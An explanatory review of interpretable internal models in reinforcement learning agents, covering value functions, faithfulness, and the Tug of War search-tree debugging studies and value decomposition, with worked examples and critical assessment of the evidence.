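# Interpretable internal models in reinforcement learning agents: debugging, trust and composition

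## What is an interpretable internal model, and what should it make easier?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn it reward. Engineers have applied it to games, robots, traffic signals and recommender systems. Most current agents store what they have learned in neural networks. A person can work out almost nothing from a network's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) about why the agent moved left rather than right.

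Some agents are designed to contain an interpretable internal model, which is a part that helps choose the agent's actions and whose contents a person can read. Those contents may be concepts, predictions, values or rules. In *A Survey on Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, Glanois, Weng and colleagues (2021) write that engineers can debug and correct such systems more easily, that users would arguably find them more trustworthy, and that what the systems learn may transfer better to new domains. Each of these expectations depends on premises that an experiment could check.

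### A paddle game

A small example introduces the vocabulary. A ball bounces around a court, and the agent controls a paddle at the bottom edge. Many times a second it chooses an action, which is to move the paddle left, move it right or keep it still. Each return of the ball earns a reward of +1, and a miss earns -1 and ends the round. The state is everything about the present moment that affects what happens next, here the position and velocity of the ball and the position of the paddle. The agent may receive only an observation, which leaves part of the state hidden. For example, a single image of the screen shows where the ball is but not which way it is moving.

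The policy, usually written $\pi$, is the rule by which the agent chooses an action in each state. A good policy has to take the future into account, because the reward for moving left now arrives only when the ball comes down. The agent's objective is therefore the return, the sum of all future rewards, with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1:

$$r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

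With $\gamma = 0.9$, a point that arrives three steps from now counts for $0.9^3$, or about 0.73.

A value function estimates this return. Saulières (2025), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, writes $V^\pi(s)$ for the return to expect from state $s$ under policy $\pi$, and $Q^\pi(s,a)$ for the return to expect if the agent first takes action $a$ and follows $\pi$ afterwards. If the ball is falling to the left of the paddle, the value of "left" should be higher than the value of "right". Q-learning, a standard method, corrects such estimates after every step:

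$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\big(r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\big)$$

Here $r$ is the reward received and $s'$ is the state the agent has reached. The bracket is the gap between the old estimate and a better-informed one, and the learning rate $\alpha$ is the fraction of that gap to close. Suppose the estimate for "left" is 0.20, the step brings no reward, the best action in the next state has an estimate of 0.60, $\gamma$ is 0.9 and $\alpha$ is 0.1. The better-informed estimate is 0.54, so the estimate for "left" rises to 0.234. After many thousands of these corrections, the agent can play well by always taking the action with the highest estimated value.

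A world model predicts the next state, and sometimes the reward, from the present state and an action. The procedure above has no such model, so it doesn't predict where the ball will go. An agent with a world model can plan by running the model forward from "left", "right" and "stay", continuing each imagined sequence for some number of steps, adding up the predicted rewards, and taking the first action of the best sequence. An agent without a world model reacts, going straight from the state or observation to an action. The usual names for these two families of methods are model-based and model-free (Li, 2022, *Reinforcement Learning in Practice*).

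An agent can be called model-based even if its world model plays no part in its decisions. Glanois and colleagues note that some model-based methods use the learned model only as a simulator to train a model-free policy. That policy can then act alone. An engineer could read the world model to learn something about how the agent learned, but not to find out why it just moved left, so such a model falls outside the definition of an interpretable internal model.

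### Four places for a readable part

Glanois and colleagues divide the field into readable inputs, readable models of transitions and rewards, and readable decision-making, which includes both value functions and policies. Reading a value function is quite different from reading a policy, so it helps to separate them, which gives four parts of an agent that can be readable.

The description of the state comes first. The agent's perception can produce "ball 12 units left of the paddle, falling" instead of a long list of unnamed numbers. The strict form of this idea is the concept bottleneck, a layer of named quantities through which all information must pass before the agent chooses an action.

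A person can also read a planning agent's predictions. The paddle agent could draw the path it expects the ball to take over the next twenty steps, and an observer could lay it over the ball's actual path. If the predicted ball goes through the side wall where the real one bounces, the observer can see that something is wrong without knowing anything about neural networks.

An agent's action values, such as 0.8 for left and 0.3 for right, show which action it rates higher and by how much, but hardly anything about why. Some designs therefore split the value into named parts, such as one estimate for points won and another for energy used to move the paddle.

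The last part is the action rule itself, such as "if the ball will land left of the paddle, move left". Saulières catalogues several forms it can take, including decision trees, sets of logical rules, equations, short programs, graphs, and hierarchies in which an upper policy chooses among sub-tasks that may have readable names.

An agent can be readable in one of these places and opaque in the others. Glanois and colleagues apply two tests to each component. A component is simulatable if a person can work through its computation by hand, and decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation makes sense on its own. The type of model doesn't guarantee either property. A very deep decision tree is not simulatable, while a neural network with a handful of units may be. A rule such as "if feature 17 exceeds 0.4, move left" is simulatable but not decomposable if nobody knows what feature 17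 stands for.

### What readable does not mean

The usual alternative to a readable agent is a post hoc explanation, in which a separate method explains a decision by an agent that wasn't built to be readable. A saliency map is a common example. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Milani, Topin and colleagues, 2022) describes one method that blurs one area of the input image at a time, measures how much the policy's output changes, and marks the areas where the change is large.

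Distillation trains a simpler model, such as a decision tree, to imitate a neural policy. If the tree then replaces the network in controlling the paddle, it is an interpretable internal model and should be judged by how well it plays. If the network keeps playing and the tree is used only to explain it, the tree is a post hoc explanation. Milani and colleagues warn that such an explanation only approximates the policy. The tree has also learned only from the states in its training examples, so it may not predict well what the network will do in unfamiliar ones.

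Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reflects what caused the decision. When a readable part of a model drives its decisions, an explanation based on that part is guaranteed to be faithful only to what happens within it. Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI*, discuss systems in which a neural network produces symbols and explicit rules reason over them. They write that an explanation that traces the rules is faithful to the rules but doesn't show how the network arrived at the symbols. One of their examples is a driving system that must stop at red lights and for pedestrians. Both require the same action, so the network can learn to label pedestrians as red lights and still get every training decision right. The explanation can then give a red light as the reason for stopping when the car has stopped for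 a pedestrian.

The model can also lose faithfulness if the policy receives the raw image alongside the named quantities, because the policy may then rely on the image and ignore those quantities. An experimenter can check for this by overwriting a named quantity, such as changing the ball's reported position from left to right, and watching whether the paddle follows.

Being readable is also different from being modular or verified. An agent is modular if an engineer can replace one part without changing the others, which is possible even when every part is opaque. A part is verified if someone has proved that it meets a formal specification. An engineer can read a twenty-line rule and find it sensible without having proved that it never lets a ball through. Marra and colleagues point out that even a model that provably satisfies its specification may not do what the user wanted, because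 the specification did not capture the user's intention or the symbols no longer match their intended meanings.

### Failures, faults and debugging

Engineers of dependable computer systems have long distinguished between faults, errors and failures, as Avizienis, Laprie and colleagues do in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*. Laprie's *Dependability and Resilience of Computing Systems* links them in a chain: an activated fault leads to an error, the error propagates into a failure, and the failure may cause new faults elsewhere. For a learning agent, a coarser distinction between failures and faults is enough. A failure is observable bad behaviour, such as a missed ball. A fault is the error inside the agent that causes the failure, such as a world model in which balls pass through the wall.

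The distinction matters because many different faults can cause the same failure. *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026) proposes a set of deliberately broken agents, several of them in a six-by-six grid with large treasures worth 10, small treasures worth 1 and pits worth −5. One fault cuts the reward for a large treasure to 1.5. Another adds a penalty per step, which makes it more rewarding to stay near the small treasures. A third sets the discount factor to 0.3 instead of 0.99. A large treasure five steps away is then worth $10 \times 0.3^5$, about 0.02, and a small one a step away is worth 0.3; with the proper discount factor they would be worth about 9.5 and 0.99. In all three cases an observer would see roughly the same behaviour, an agent that settles for small treasures, but each fault needs a different repair.

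These examples also show that a fault often originates outside the agent, in its training. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists the environment, the reward, the observation, the action space, exploration, the simulator and the deployment pipeline among the places to search. *Faults in Deep Reinforcement Learning Programs* (2021), a taxonomy of real programming faults, includes a case of "missing exploration", in which the agent failed to take the random actions it needed to learn. Such an agent ends up with a region of bad value estimates. *Toward Debugging Deep Reinforcement Learning Programs with RLExplorer* (2024) separates symptoms from root causes and notes that a fault can show up in the behaviour of various components.

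Debugging means noticing a failure, locating the fault, repairing it and checking that the repair worked, but the literature uses the term more loosely. Rachum and colleagues treat "debugging" and "diagnosis" as synonyms. Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, use "debugging" both for confirming an agent's behaviour before deployment and for investigating what went wrong afterwards. This loose usage makes it easy to confuse three findings: that a fault became visible, that someone repaired it, and that an uninterpretable agent would have been harder to repair. An experiment can establish the first without establishing the other two.

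### The argument from debugging

Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

1. The fault lies in the readable part, or leaves a recognisable trace there.
2. The readable part is faithful, so that what a person reads in it is what drives the behaviour.
3. A person can tell wrong contents from right ones in a reasonable time.
4. Correcting those contents, or retraining the part, cures the failure without causing others.

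If all four hold, a person can use the readable part to find and repair the fault. The readable part makes this *easier* only if the same person would do worse with an equally capable agent that lacks it. Without it, they can still watch the agent play, go through the training code and retrain. A discount factor of 0.3, for example, is one line in a program, and an engineer might find it sooner there than in any display of values.

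A trace can even mislead an engineer. Rachum and colleagues predict that at least one of the explanation methods in their proposed test will make repairs worse for at least one fault, because the method will report a real symptom that isn't the cause. In the paddle game, an engineer might read that the agent puts a low value on moving right from the left-hand wall, and correct those values by hand. If the values were low because the agent never tried that move in training, the correction would leave many other gaps of the same kind.

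Their design comes closest to the experiment that the debugging claim needs. It is so far a plan without results. A language model that writes code plays the developer: it receives a broken agent and an explanation method, may use the method as often as its budget allows, and submits a repaired agent. The score is

$$\frac{P_{\text{post}} - P_{\text{broken}}}{P_{\text{clean}} - P_{\text{broken}}}$$

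limited to the range from 0 to 1, where the three quantities are the performance of the repaired, the broken and the never-broken agent. If the never-broken agent earns 20 points, the broken one 8 and the repaired one 17, the score is 0.75. One control group of runs receives no explanation method. If those runs reach 14 points, they score 0.5, and the method gets credit only for the difference of 0.25. Another control receives a plain description of the fault, which gives a rough idea of the best that any explanation could achieve.

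This design keeps the agent the same and varies the explanation. The claim about interpretable internal models concerns how engineers build the agent, so a test of it must also vary the agent. It should compare an agent that has a readable part with one that doesn't. Both should perform equally well before the damage, and engineers should have the same tools and the same amount of time to repair the same fault in each. If the agents aren't equally capable at the start, a difference in repair may only reflect a difference in how well they learn. Ideally, another group would repair the readable agent with its readable part hidden. Glanois and colleagues expect interpretable systems to be easier to train and to need less data. If they are right, a quick repair may be due entirely to easier retraining, even when engineers can see the readable part.

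Few papers on explainable reinforcement learning compare explanation methods in any way. Of the 238 papers in Saulières's survey that fall squarely within the field, 55 compare their method's explanations with those of another method, and 55 ran a user study.

### The argument from trust

The claim about trust must be about calibrated trust, which means relying on an agent where it performs well and not where it performs badly. More trust is not a benefit in itself, since the agent may not deserve it. For a readable part to help with calibration, it must be faithful, and a person must be able to learn from it where the agent is strong and where it is weak. This is harder than following individual decisions. The person must then act on what they have learned, taking over in situations the agent handles badly and otherwise letting it play. Even a perfectly readable agent may not be enough for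 this, because trust also depends on things like a person's goals and aversion to risk, as Glanois and colleagues concede.

Questionnaires alone cannot test this argument. *ReShap* (2026), a study of interpretable policies, uses two common measures. In one task, participants receive a readable policy and some game states and work out which action the agent would take. In the other, they watch paired clips of the original agent and its interpretable counterpart and rate their trust in each on a five-point scale. Only the prediction task has a right answer, and an agent that looks competent can receive a high trust rating even if it is not. Milani and colleagues raise the same worry about explanations that sound plausible but are not valid, which may increase trust that has no basis in how the agent decides.

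A better test would use an agent whose weaknesses the experimenters know, such as a paddle agent that plays well except against fast balls. Before each ball, participants would decide whether to let the agent play or take over, and the experimenters would measure how often they decide correctly. Some participants would see the agent's readable part, while others would work with an equally capable agent that has none. Success at debugging would not replace this experiment, because debugging and trust involve different audiences. Gyevnar and Towers argue that an explanation designed for finding faults will help researchers but will not calibrate end users' trust.

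### The argument from composition

Composition means building a working system from separately made or separately trained parts, or reusing a part in a new system. Two parts can work together only if one produces output that the other can take as input. They need a common format and a common meaning for what they exchange, and the common meaning is harder to achieve. Marra and colleagues give the example of a network that receives the numbers 0.7 and 0.2 as probabilities of independent events. The chance of both events is the product, 0.14, but nothing forces an ordinary network to combine the numbers that way. Limiting its output to the range from 0 to 1 does not make that output a probability.

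The driving system that reports pedestrians as red lights shows how a mismatch can become dangerous. The mistake is harmless in the car engineers trained it for, because that car stops for both. Suppose they reuse its perception in an emergency vehicle, which may cross red lights but must still stop for people. The output has the format and names the new vehicle expects, but it reports a pedestrian as a red light, so the vehicle doesn't stop.

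The argument for composition is that engineers can catch such mismatches before connecting readable parts, by comparing what "red light" means in one part with what the rest of the system needs it to mean. This argument makes three assumptions. The first is that the names can be trusted, which is not true in the driving example, at least until someone tests the perception on pedestrians alone. The second is that a part behaves the same way in its new surroundings. A model of the ball's flight that learned only from slow balls may be useless in a faster game, even if it is easy to read. The third is that good parts make a good whole. According to Marra and colleagues, researchers still need to work out when guarantees about components extend to the complete system.

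Engineers also combine parts that nobody can interpret, by fixing the format of the numbers passed between them and training the combined system a little longer. To test whether interpretability makes combining parts easier, an experimenter would connect interpretable parts from separately trained systems, then measure how well the result performs immediately and how much extra training it needs to match a system trained as a whole. The control would use equally capable and equally replaceable parts that exchange numbers without named meanings. If those parts work together equally well, the benefit comes from modularity rather than interpretability.

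## Can people find faults by inspecting an agent's predicted futures?

An interpretable model helps with debugging only if a person can tell its wrong contents from its right ones in a reasonable time. Predicted futures look promising because anyone who knows the task can spot an impossible one, such as a ball going through a wall. A group at Oregon State University tried this with an agent for a much larger game, in which a single decision can involve thousands of predictions. The group had earlier tried different kinds of explanation for an agent without a world model, and none was clearly best. Dodge, Anderson and colleagues speculate in *From “no clear winner” to an effective Explainable Artificial Intelligence process* that people may find it hard to form a coherent picture of an agent that has no coherent model itself.

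### The Tug of War agent

Lam, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Identifying Reasoning Flaws in Planning-Based RL Using Tree Explanations*, describe an agent that plays Tug of War, a two-player strategy game they built on the StarCraft 2 engine. The map has a top and a bottom lane, and each player has a base at one end of each lane. Every 30 seconds, both players choose a lane and buy buildings for it. Each building then produces one unit per round, and the units march down the lane and fight without further instructions. The three types of unit are marines, which beat immortals, immortals, which beat banelings, and banelings, which beat marines. Players can also buy up to three pylons, which raise their income. The first player to destroy an enemy base wins. If all the bases survive 40 rounds, the player with the weakest base loses. The agent receives a reward only at the end of the game, 1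 for a win and 0 for a loss.

The agent receives a short description of the game instead of an image. It lists the round number, the health of all four bases, the agent's unspent money, both players' buildings and pylons, and the number of units of each type in each quarter of each lane. This abstract state leaves out the exact position and health of individual units, but a person can read all of it.

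The agent has three learned components. A transition model predicts the next abstract state from the present one and both players' purchases. An action ranker scores possible purchases, and a value function estimates the probability of winning from a given state. The agent uses them to choose a purchase as follows:

1. The action ranker scores the purchases that the agent can afford, which may number in the tens of thousands, and keeps the best 20. It does the same from the opponent's side and keeps 10.
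2. The transition model predicts the state 30 seconds later for each of the 200 pairs of purchases.
3. From each predicted state the agent repeats both steps with 5 purchases of its own and 3 of the opponent's. This gives up to 3,000 predicted states one minute ahead.
4. The value function estimates the probability of winning from each of these final states.
5. The agent passes the estimates back up the tree, assuming that it will always choose the best option for itself and that the opponent will always choose the worst one for the agent. It then makes the purchase with the highest resulting value.

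The last step is called minimax. Let $T(s,a,b)$ be the state that the transition model predicts when the agent buys $a$ and the opponent buys $b$, and let $V$ be the estimated probability of winning. The value of a state $s'$ one round ahead is

$$V_1(s') = \max_{a'} \min_{b'} V\big(T(s',a',b')\big)$$

and the agent makes the purchase $a$ that maximises $\min_b V_1(T(s,a,b))$. A smaller version, with two purchases each and one round of looking ahead, shows how this works. The entries are invented probabilities that the agent wins.

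| | Opponent buys marines | Opponent buys banelings | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent buys marines | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Agent buys immortals | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.62 |

The agent buys immortals, because 0.62 is the better of the two worst cases.

The ranker and the value function come from one neural network, which the group trained for two days on games against earlier versions of the agent. The network estimates $Q(s,a)$, and the value of a state is the highest estimate for any purchase in it. The network also splits each estimate by how the game might end. The transition model is a separate network, trained on recorded games.

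The search tree fits the definition of an interpretable internal model because the agent chooses its purchase by comparing the numbers in it. The networks that produce those numbers remain opaque, so a person can see that the agent predicts a base will have 400 points of health, but not why.

### Why check predictions one at a time?

Lam and colleagues argue that people don't need to follow 3,000 futures at once, which nobody can do. If the search combines its inputs correctly, a bad purchase must come from an error in one of the learned components. A person can therefore check individual predictions against the rules of the game, even if the agent plays better than they do. For example, it takes no skill at strategy to see that a prediction is wrong when a base regains health, because the rules don't allow it.

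The search looks only two rounds ahead in a game of up to 40, but this need not undermine the argument, because an exact value function would account for everything after the second round. However, people can tell from the rules whether a base can regain health, but not whether the value function should put the probability of winning at 84% or 89%. Participants in a later study of this agent asked where the percentages came from, which the tree doesn't show. People can only look for inconsistencies, such as two nearly identical states with very different values.

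Pruning is a more serious problem. When the ranker discards a purchase, the tree contains no predictions about it. The agent could then make a poor choice even if every remaining prediction is correct, because the best purchase was never compared with the others. The error is in a learned component, as the argument says, but someone who reads only the tree won't see it unless they think of the missing purchase themselves.

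An agent can also play badly even if its components learned without error. The transition model outputs a single next state, but damage in Tug of War is partly random. Suppose a base has 300 points of health and faces an attack that does either 100 or 500 points of damage, with equal probability. The base ends up with 200 points or none, so the average is 100. A model that predicts this average perfectly shows the base surviving, even though there is a 50% chance of losing the game. Lam and colleagues acknowledge the simplification and report that it seems adequate for strong play.

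Minimax introduces another error by treating the opponent as if it could see the agent's purchase before replying. Dodge, Khanna and colleagues (2021) explain in *After-Action Review for AI (AAR/AI)* that neither player knows the other's purchase until both have committed. This matters in a game where each type of unit beats another. With the numbers in the table above, an agent that randomly bought marines about a quarter of the time and immortals otherwise would win about 66% of games whatever the opponent bought. Minimax guarantees only 62%, even if all four numbers are exactly right.

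A prediction that breaks the rules of the game reveals an error in the agent, but the agent may still have made a bad choice even if every prediction in the tree looks sensible.

### What the builders found in lost games

Lam and colleagues tested whether people could find errors at all. The five participants were the three main developers of the software and the two main designers of the agent. They worked together over several sessions, spending about four hours looking for flaws in 13 games the agent had lost. They could replay each game, stop at any decision and open the search tree. The display began with the line of play the agent considered best, and they could expand the alternatives.

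The team learned little from decisions early in the game, because a strong agent can recover from almost any opening and so gives most purchases similar values. They looked instead at decisions just before a sudden drop in the estimated probability of winning, and at decisions where the estimates differed sharply between purchases.

Several of the errors they found there broke the rules of the game. In one tree, the agent predicted that a base would be almost destroyed and then have more health a round later. Another tree contained enemy immortals, although the enemy had no building that could produce them. The team also compared two branches in which both players bought only in the top lane. The bottom lane should have looked the same in both, but the predicted number of marines there differed.

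The value estimates also contained errors. Two almost identical sequences of purchases led to almost identical states, yet the agent's predicted likely route to victory was destroying the enemy's top base in one and the bottom base in the other. In another case, the predicted health of the agent's own base was about zero, which should have ended the game. The search continued for another round and gave the agent some chance of winning from a state that could not exist. Lam and colleagues note that this may be a flaw in how the program builds the tree, since it could have treated near-zero health as zero and stopped. If so, the assumption that only the learned components can be wrong is false.

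Most of these errors were easy to describe in general terms, so the team wrote a script to search every tree from six lost games for more cases of rising health. In four of those games, at its last decision before losing, the agent predicted that a base would gain health. Some of the predicted gains exceeded 10%.

This is good evidence that faults became visible, but much weaker evidence that they lost the games, because the team examined only defeats. The agent may make the same impossible predictions in games it wins, which the team could easily have checked by running the script on those games. Bases also tend to be weak just before a defeat, so if the transition model predicts the health of weak bases badly, its errors will cluster at the end of lost games even if they don't change what the agent buys.

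The team's explanation was that late in training the agent usually wins, so it learns little about what happens when its bases are weak. That would be a fault in the training data, which the tree does not show. This explanation is plausible, but the case study did not test it.

### Rules that search the tree automatically

*Beyond Value* (Lam, Tabatabai and colleagues, 2022) builds a more general method from the script. It adapts CheckList, a method for testing language software in which a person writes a template and a program turns it into thousands of test sentences. In the version for planning agents, a tester writes a rule describing something the agent should never, or hardly ever, predict. A program searches a database of stored trees for matches, plots how many occur at each decision and highlights them in the tree.

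The method has three classes of rule. A static rule concerns a single predicted state. For example, there should be no immortals in a lane without a building that produces them. A transition rule compares a state with the one predicted to follow it. A symmetry rule compares the agent's prediction for a real situation with its prediction for an altered copy. For example, if the tester swaps the top and bottom lanes, the lanes should also be swapped in the prediction, with nothing else changed. To check symmetry rules, the program has to run the agent's networks on situations that never arose in the game.

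The rule that base health cannot rise is a transition rule. A base starts with 2,000 points, and the tester can ask for every predicted transition in which

$$\text{health after} - \text{health before} > 5$$

The margin of 5 filters out trivial errors. For example, one tree contains a predicted rise from 1,991 to 1,994, which breaks the rules of the game but would be too small to count as a match.

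The agent's developers applied the rule to one game that the agent had lost, though it won 80% to 90% of its games against agents without a world model. The game had 29 decisions, whose trees contained 103,520 predicted transitions. In 26,540 of these (about 26%), the health of the enemy's top base rose by more than 5 points. These violations occurred at almost every decision after the first two. When the developers checked the agent's own top base, they found 2,403 violations at five decisions.

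The static rule about immortals flagged 663 impossible states, 611 of them in the tree for the last decision before the defeat. The same rule for banelings flagged only two. The developers suggested that the agent had learned more about banelings because they are cheaper and it buys them more often. A third rule flagged damage to an enemy base in a lane where the agent had no buildings. There were 6,311 such cases, all within the first five decisions.

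Randomness in the game cannot explain predictions of rising health, because if health doesn't rise in any possible outcome, it cannot rise on average either. The 26,540 violations are not all separate faults, since a single network makes all the predictions and one gap in what it has learned can cause violations in thousands of branches.

Surprisingly, the agent wins most of its games despite its poor grasp of the rules. One possible explanation is that minimax compares only the worst case for each purchase, so some errors don't affect the choice. In the small table, suppose a wrong prediction about health raises the 0.80 in the top left to 0.90. The agent still buys immortals, because the worst case for marines is still 0.55. If a similar error raises the 0.55 to 0.66, the agent switches to marines. An experimenter could find out which kind of error is more common by correcting the health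 in every state that breaks the rules, running the search again and counting how many purchases change. Neither of the two papers by Lam and colleagues reports such a test, so it is unclear how many of the violations mattered.

The rules let engineers check predicted futures that never happened. Engineers can compare a prediction with what followed only for the purchases that the two players made, and almost all of the tree concerns other purchases. A rule that holds in every possible game applies to those as well.

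Lam and colleagues then asked whether people who had not built the agent could write such rules. They recruited seven graduate students who had taken a course in reinforcement learning but did not know the game. After a 30-minute tutorial, the students spent the rest of a two-hour session writing as many rules as they could, with a sheet of examples beside them. The researchers judged 98 of the resulting 126 rules to be sound, meaning that any violation is certainly an error by the agent. Another 12 described things that usually hold, so a violation deserves a closer look. The remaining 16 were wrong about the game and would have raised false alarms.

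The 110 usable rules were fairly varied. Of these, 61 concerned cause and effect, such as a chance of winning after a base has fallen. Another 22 concerned symmetry, 20 concerned values outside their possible range, and 7 concerned quantities that can only move in one direction. About two thirds were neither copies of the examples nor based on errors the students had been shown. Students who wrote more rules did not necessarily write more varied ones. One student wrote 41 usable rules, mostly about the limits of a few quantities, while another wrote 13 that covered ten different kinds of error.

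These results show that people with some training can quickly learn to write tests for this agent. The study didn't measure how many of the agent's faults those tests would catch, because it counted rules and had no list of known faults to compare them with, and a sound rule may never find a fault. The method also requires states with named contents, so it doesn't work for agents that plan over learned states nobody can read.

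### Does a review procedure help?

The group also studied people with no background in AI, using a procedure adapted from After-Action Review, which the US Army developed in the 1970s for discussing training exercises. Participants discuss what was supposed to happen, what did happen, why, and what to do differently. In After-Action Review for AI, a facilitator explains the task and the agent's objective, and the reviewer then works through these questions one decision at a time.

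Khanna, Dodge and colleagues (2022), in *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI*, tested the procedure on 65 people who had played real-time strategy games but had never taken a class in AI. Of these, 33 people, chosen at random, followed the procedure and 32 did not. Everyone watched the same game, which the agent lost, and looked for problems in the search trees of two decisions. For every problem they reported, those who followed the procedure also had to say what was wrong, why, and what they would change. They could label each problem, and they had to finish one row of the tree before moving to the next. The other group described problems in their own way and moved around the tree freely.

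The two trees contained ten known errors, five in the predicted states and five in the estimated chances of winning. Participants could earn two points for each error, one for marking the right place and one for describing the error correctly. Recall was a participant's share of the 20 available points. Precision was the participant's points divided by twice the number of problems they reported, so reporting things that were not errors lowered it.

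| | With the review procedure | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 33 | 32 |
| Average number of reports | 13.2 | 6.3 |
| Average recall | 0.233 | 0.080 |
| Average precision | 0.179 | 0.116 |

The difference in recall is large and statistically very clear ($p < 0.0001$). The difference in precision is smaller and only just significant ($p = 0.046$). The improvement in both is encouraging, because people who report twice as many problems might easily have reported mostly false ones. Khanna and colleagues write that the review group was almost six times as likely to find any given error, but that figure is an odds ratio, and recall was about three times as high.

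Both groups had the same tree, so the experiment compares two ways of using a tree and provides no evidence about interpretability. The review group's procedure combined extra questions, labels and a fixed order of work, and the experiment does not isolate the effect of any one of them. The review group also spent significantly longer on the task, which may explain some of its advantage.

The absolute scores are perhaps more informative about the tree. Even with the procedure, people earned fewer than 5 of the 20 points on average, although the study made the search much easier than it would normally be. Participants knew that the agent would lose and that there were problems to find. The display showed only 5 of the agent's 20 candidate purchases, and the researchers chose what to include so that information about every error was visible. They also exaggerated nine of the ten errors, because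 people in pilot sessions rarely noticed them at their natural size. In one case they changed the tree so that 21 marines appeared in a lane with four marine-producing buildings.

However, these participants were amateurs who had at most 40 minutes for each decision, and nobody told them what counted as a problem. The agent's builders and the graduate students were much better at finding things to report, though no study gave all three groups the same test. Inspecting predicted futures probably works best for people who know both the game and how the agent searches.

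### The same agent with most of its tree hidden

Dodge and colleagues came closest to testing whether the search tree itself helps. They recruited 22 students who knew strategy games but had not studied AI, and gave them all the same agent, game and review procedure. Eleven could explore the tree. The other eleven saw only its first level, which showed the agent's possible purchases and the value of each but no predicted states.

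The researchers counted written statements that clearly drew on the explanation. The group with the full tree made 48, and the other group made 20. Dodge, Anderson and colleagues report in their summary of the research that ten of the eleven people with the full tree made at least one such statement, compared with five of the eleven in the other group.

The two groups filed few bug reports, nine and four, but the kinds of reports differed. People without predicted states could only object to the agent's strategy, such as by asking why it had not spent all its money. People with the full tree also did this, but they checked predictions against what happened next as well. One noticed that the agent had bought only two immortals and that its prediction about marines was wrong. Another pointed out that the agent kept preparing for an attack in the bottom lane while the enemy attacked in the top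 one.

This is the best evidence in the series that predicted futures let people find errors they would otherwise miss, but it does not show that people find more real faults. The count favours the group with more to read, because only statements based on the explanation were counted. Remarks that the explanation was confusing also counted as bug reports, and there was no list of known errors to check the rest against. With eleven people in each group, a few talkative participants could account for much of the difference.

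Of the 21 participants with usable screen recordings, 10 did nothing with the explanation except pan and zoom. In an earlier study, 11 students used a paper version of the tree. Several read too much into it and described the agent's plan for the rest of the game, although the agent was only looking two rounds ahead.

### From finding errors to repairing them

The developers suggested training the agent further on states with weak bases and adding training examples that would teach the transition model to treat the lanes as independent. Both ideas follow sensibly from what they saw in the trees, but the papers report no retrained or repaired agent in either the case study or the later experiments. Khanna and colleagues count a fault as found when someone identifies the part of the explanation that shows the error, and they point out that this may not be enough to produce a fix. Their participants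 noticed wrong predictions but did not have to trace them to a cause.

To check a repair, an engineer would have to let the repaired agent play many games and compare its results with those of the original. Running the rules again would not be enough, because the engineer could add one line to the program that stops any predicted health from exceeding its previous value. This would remove all 26,540 violations but leave the transition model as badly trained as before, and it might now predict that a damaged base stays at the same health when it should be losing points. Even if the repaired agent played better, showing that the tree had made the repair easier would require a control group without the tree.

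All of this evidence comes from one research group, one game and closely related versions of one agent. The developers also built the review software's interface specifically for that game, Tug of War, according to *After Action Review for AI (AARfAI)*, the tool's page in the XAITK collection of explainable AI software. Predictions in this game are unusually easy to check, because its state fits into a short table and its rules make many predictions impossible. For a robot or a car, far fewer predictions are impossible, so a person would more often have to judge whether a possible future is unlikely.

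## What can separate value estimates reveal about failed training?

The Tug of War agent's search tree couldn't show where its winning percentages came from, because a value function combines everything that may happen later into one number. But designers often know what goes into that number, because they wrote the reward as a sum. Lunar Lander is a standard test problem in which an agent must set a spacecraft down on a pad while using little fuel. Its reward has nine components, including penalties for crashing and for running each kind of engine, and shaping rewards, small incentives for things like staying upright. Ordinary training adds the components at every step and learns only the value of the total. Value decomposition learns a separate value for each component, so an engineer whose agent has failed to learn can look for the part of the reward behind the failure.

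### Why the separate values add up

Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of $m$ components, $R(s,a) = \sum_i w_i R_i(s,a)$. An action's value under policy $\pi$ is an expected sum of rewards, and the expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations, so the components and their weights can move outside:

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \sum_i w_i R_i(s_t,a_t)\Big] = \sum_i w_i\, \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R_i(s_t,a_t)\Big] = \sum_i w_i\, Q_i^\pi(s,a)$$

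Each $Q_i^\pi$ is the return from component $i$ alone if the agent keeps behaving as it does now. The components can be arbitrarily complicated, but the reward must be their sum. If the reward is speed multiplied by balance, no separate values for speed and balance will add up to the total. Successor features, a technique for reusing what an agent has learned when its reward changes, use the same mathematics.

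The proof requires every component value to refer to the same policy. Some methods instead estimate each component's value under its own optimal policy. In *Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning*, van Seijen, Fatemi and colleagues (2017) train one network output per component by ordinary Q-learning, so each output is computed as if the next action will be the best one for its own component. The agent then takes the action with the highest summed value. One action usually can't be best for every component, so the sum overestimates the reward the agent can collect.

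*Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning* (Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues, 2017) shows how summing separate value estimates can leave an agent stuck. The agent can walk to one of two goals or stay where it is, and reaching either goal ends the episode. Suppose each goal is worth 1 and the discount factor is 0.9. Walking to a goal has a summed value of 1. If the agent stays put, the estimate for each goal is 0.9, because the agent could still walk there on the next step, and the sum is 1.8. The agent faces the same comparison at every step, so it always stays put and never collects a reward.

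Each 0.9 would look reasonable to someone debugging this agent. The numbers are faithful, because they determine what the agent does, but they are inaccurate predictions of what will happen. The fix is to evaluate every component under the policy the whole agent follows. Russell and Zimdars had already shown, in *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, that the summed values lead to the best overall policy if each component learns by Sarsa, a relative of Q-learning that updates its estimate with the action the agent actually takes next.

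Value estimates can add up exactly and still be unhelpful for debugging. van Seijen and colleagues also trained all the outputs to evaluate an agent that moves at random. This makes the sum exact, and in a fruit-collecting task this version learned better than the one with separate optima. But its values describe the future of a random agent, so an engineer can't use them to find out what the real agent is heading for. van Seijen and colleagues were aiming for faster learning, and their architecture reached above-human scores in the video game Ms. Pac-Man.

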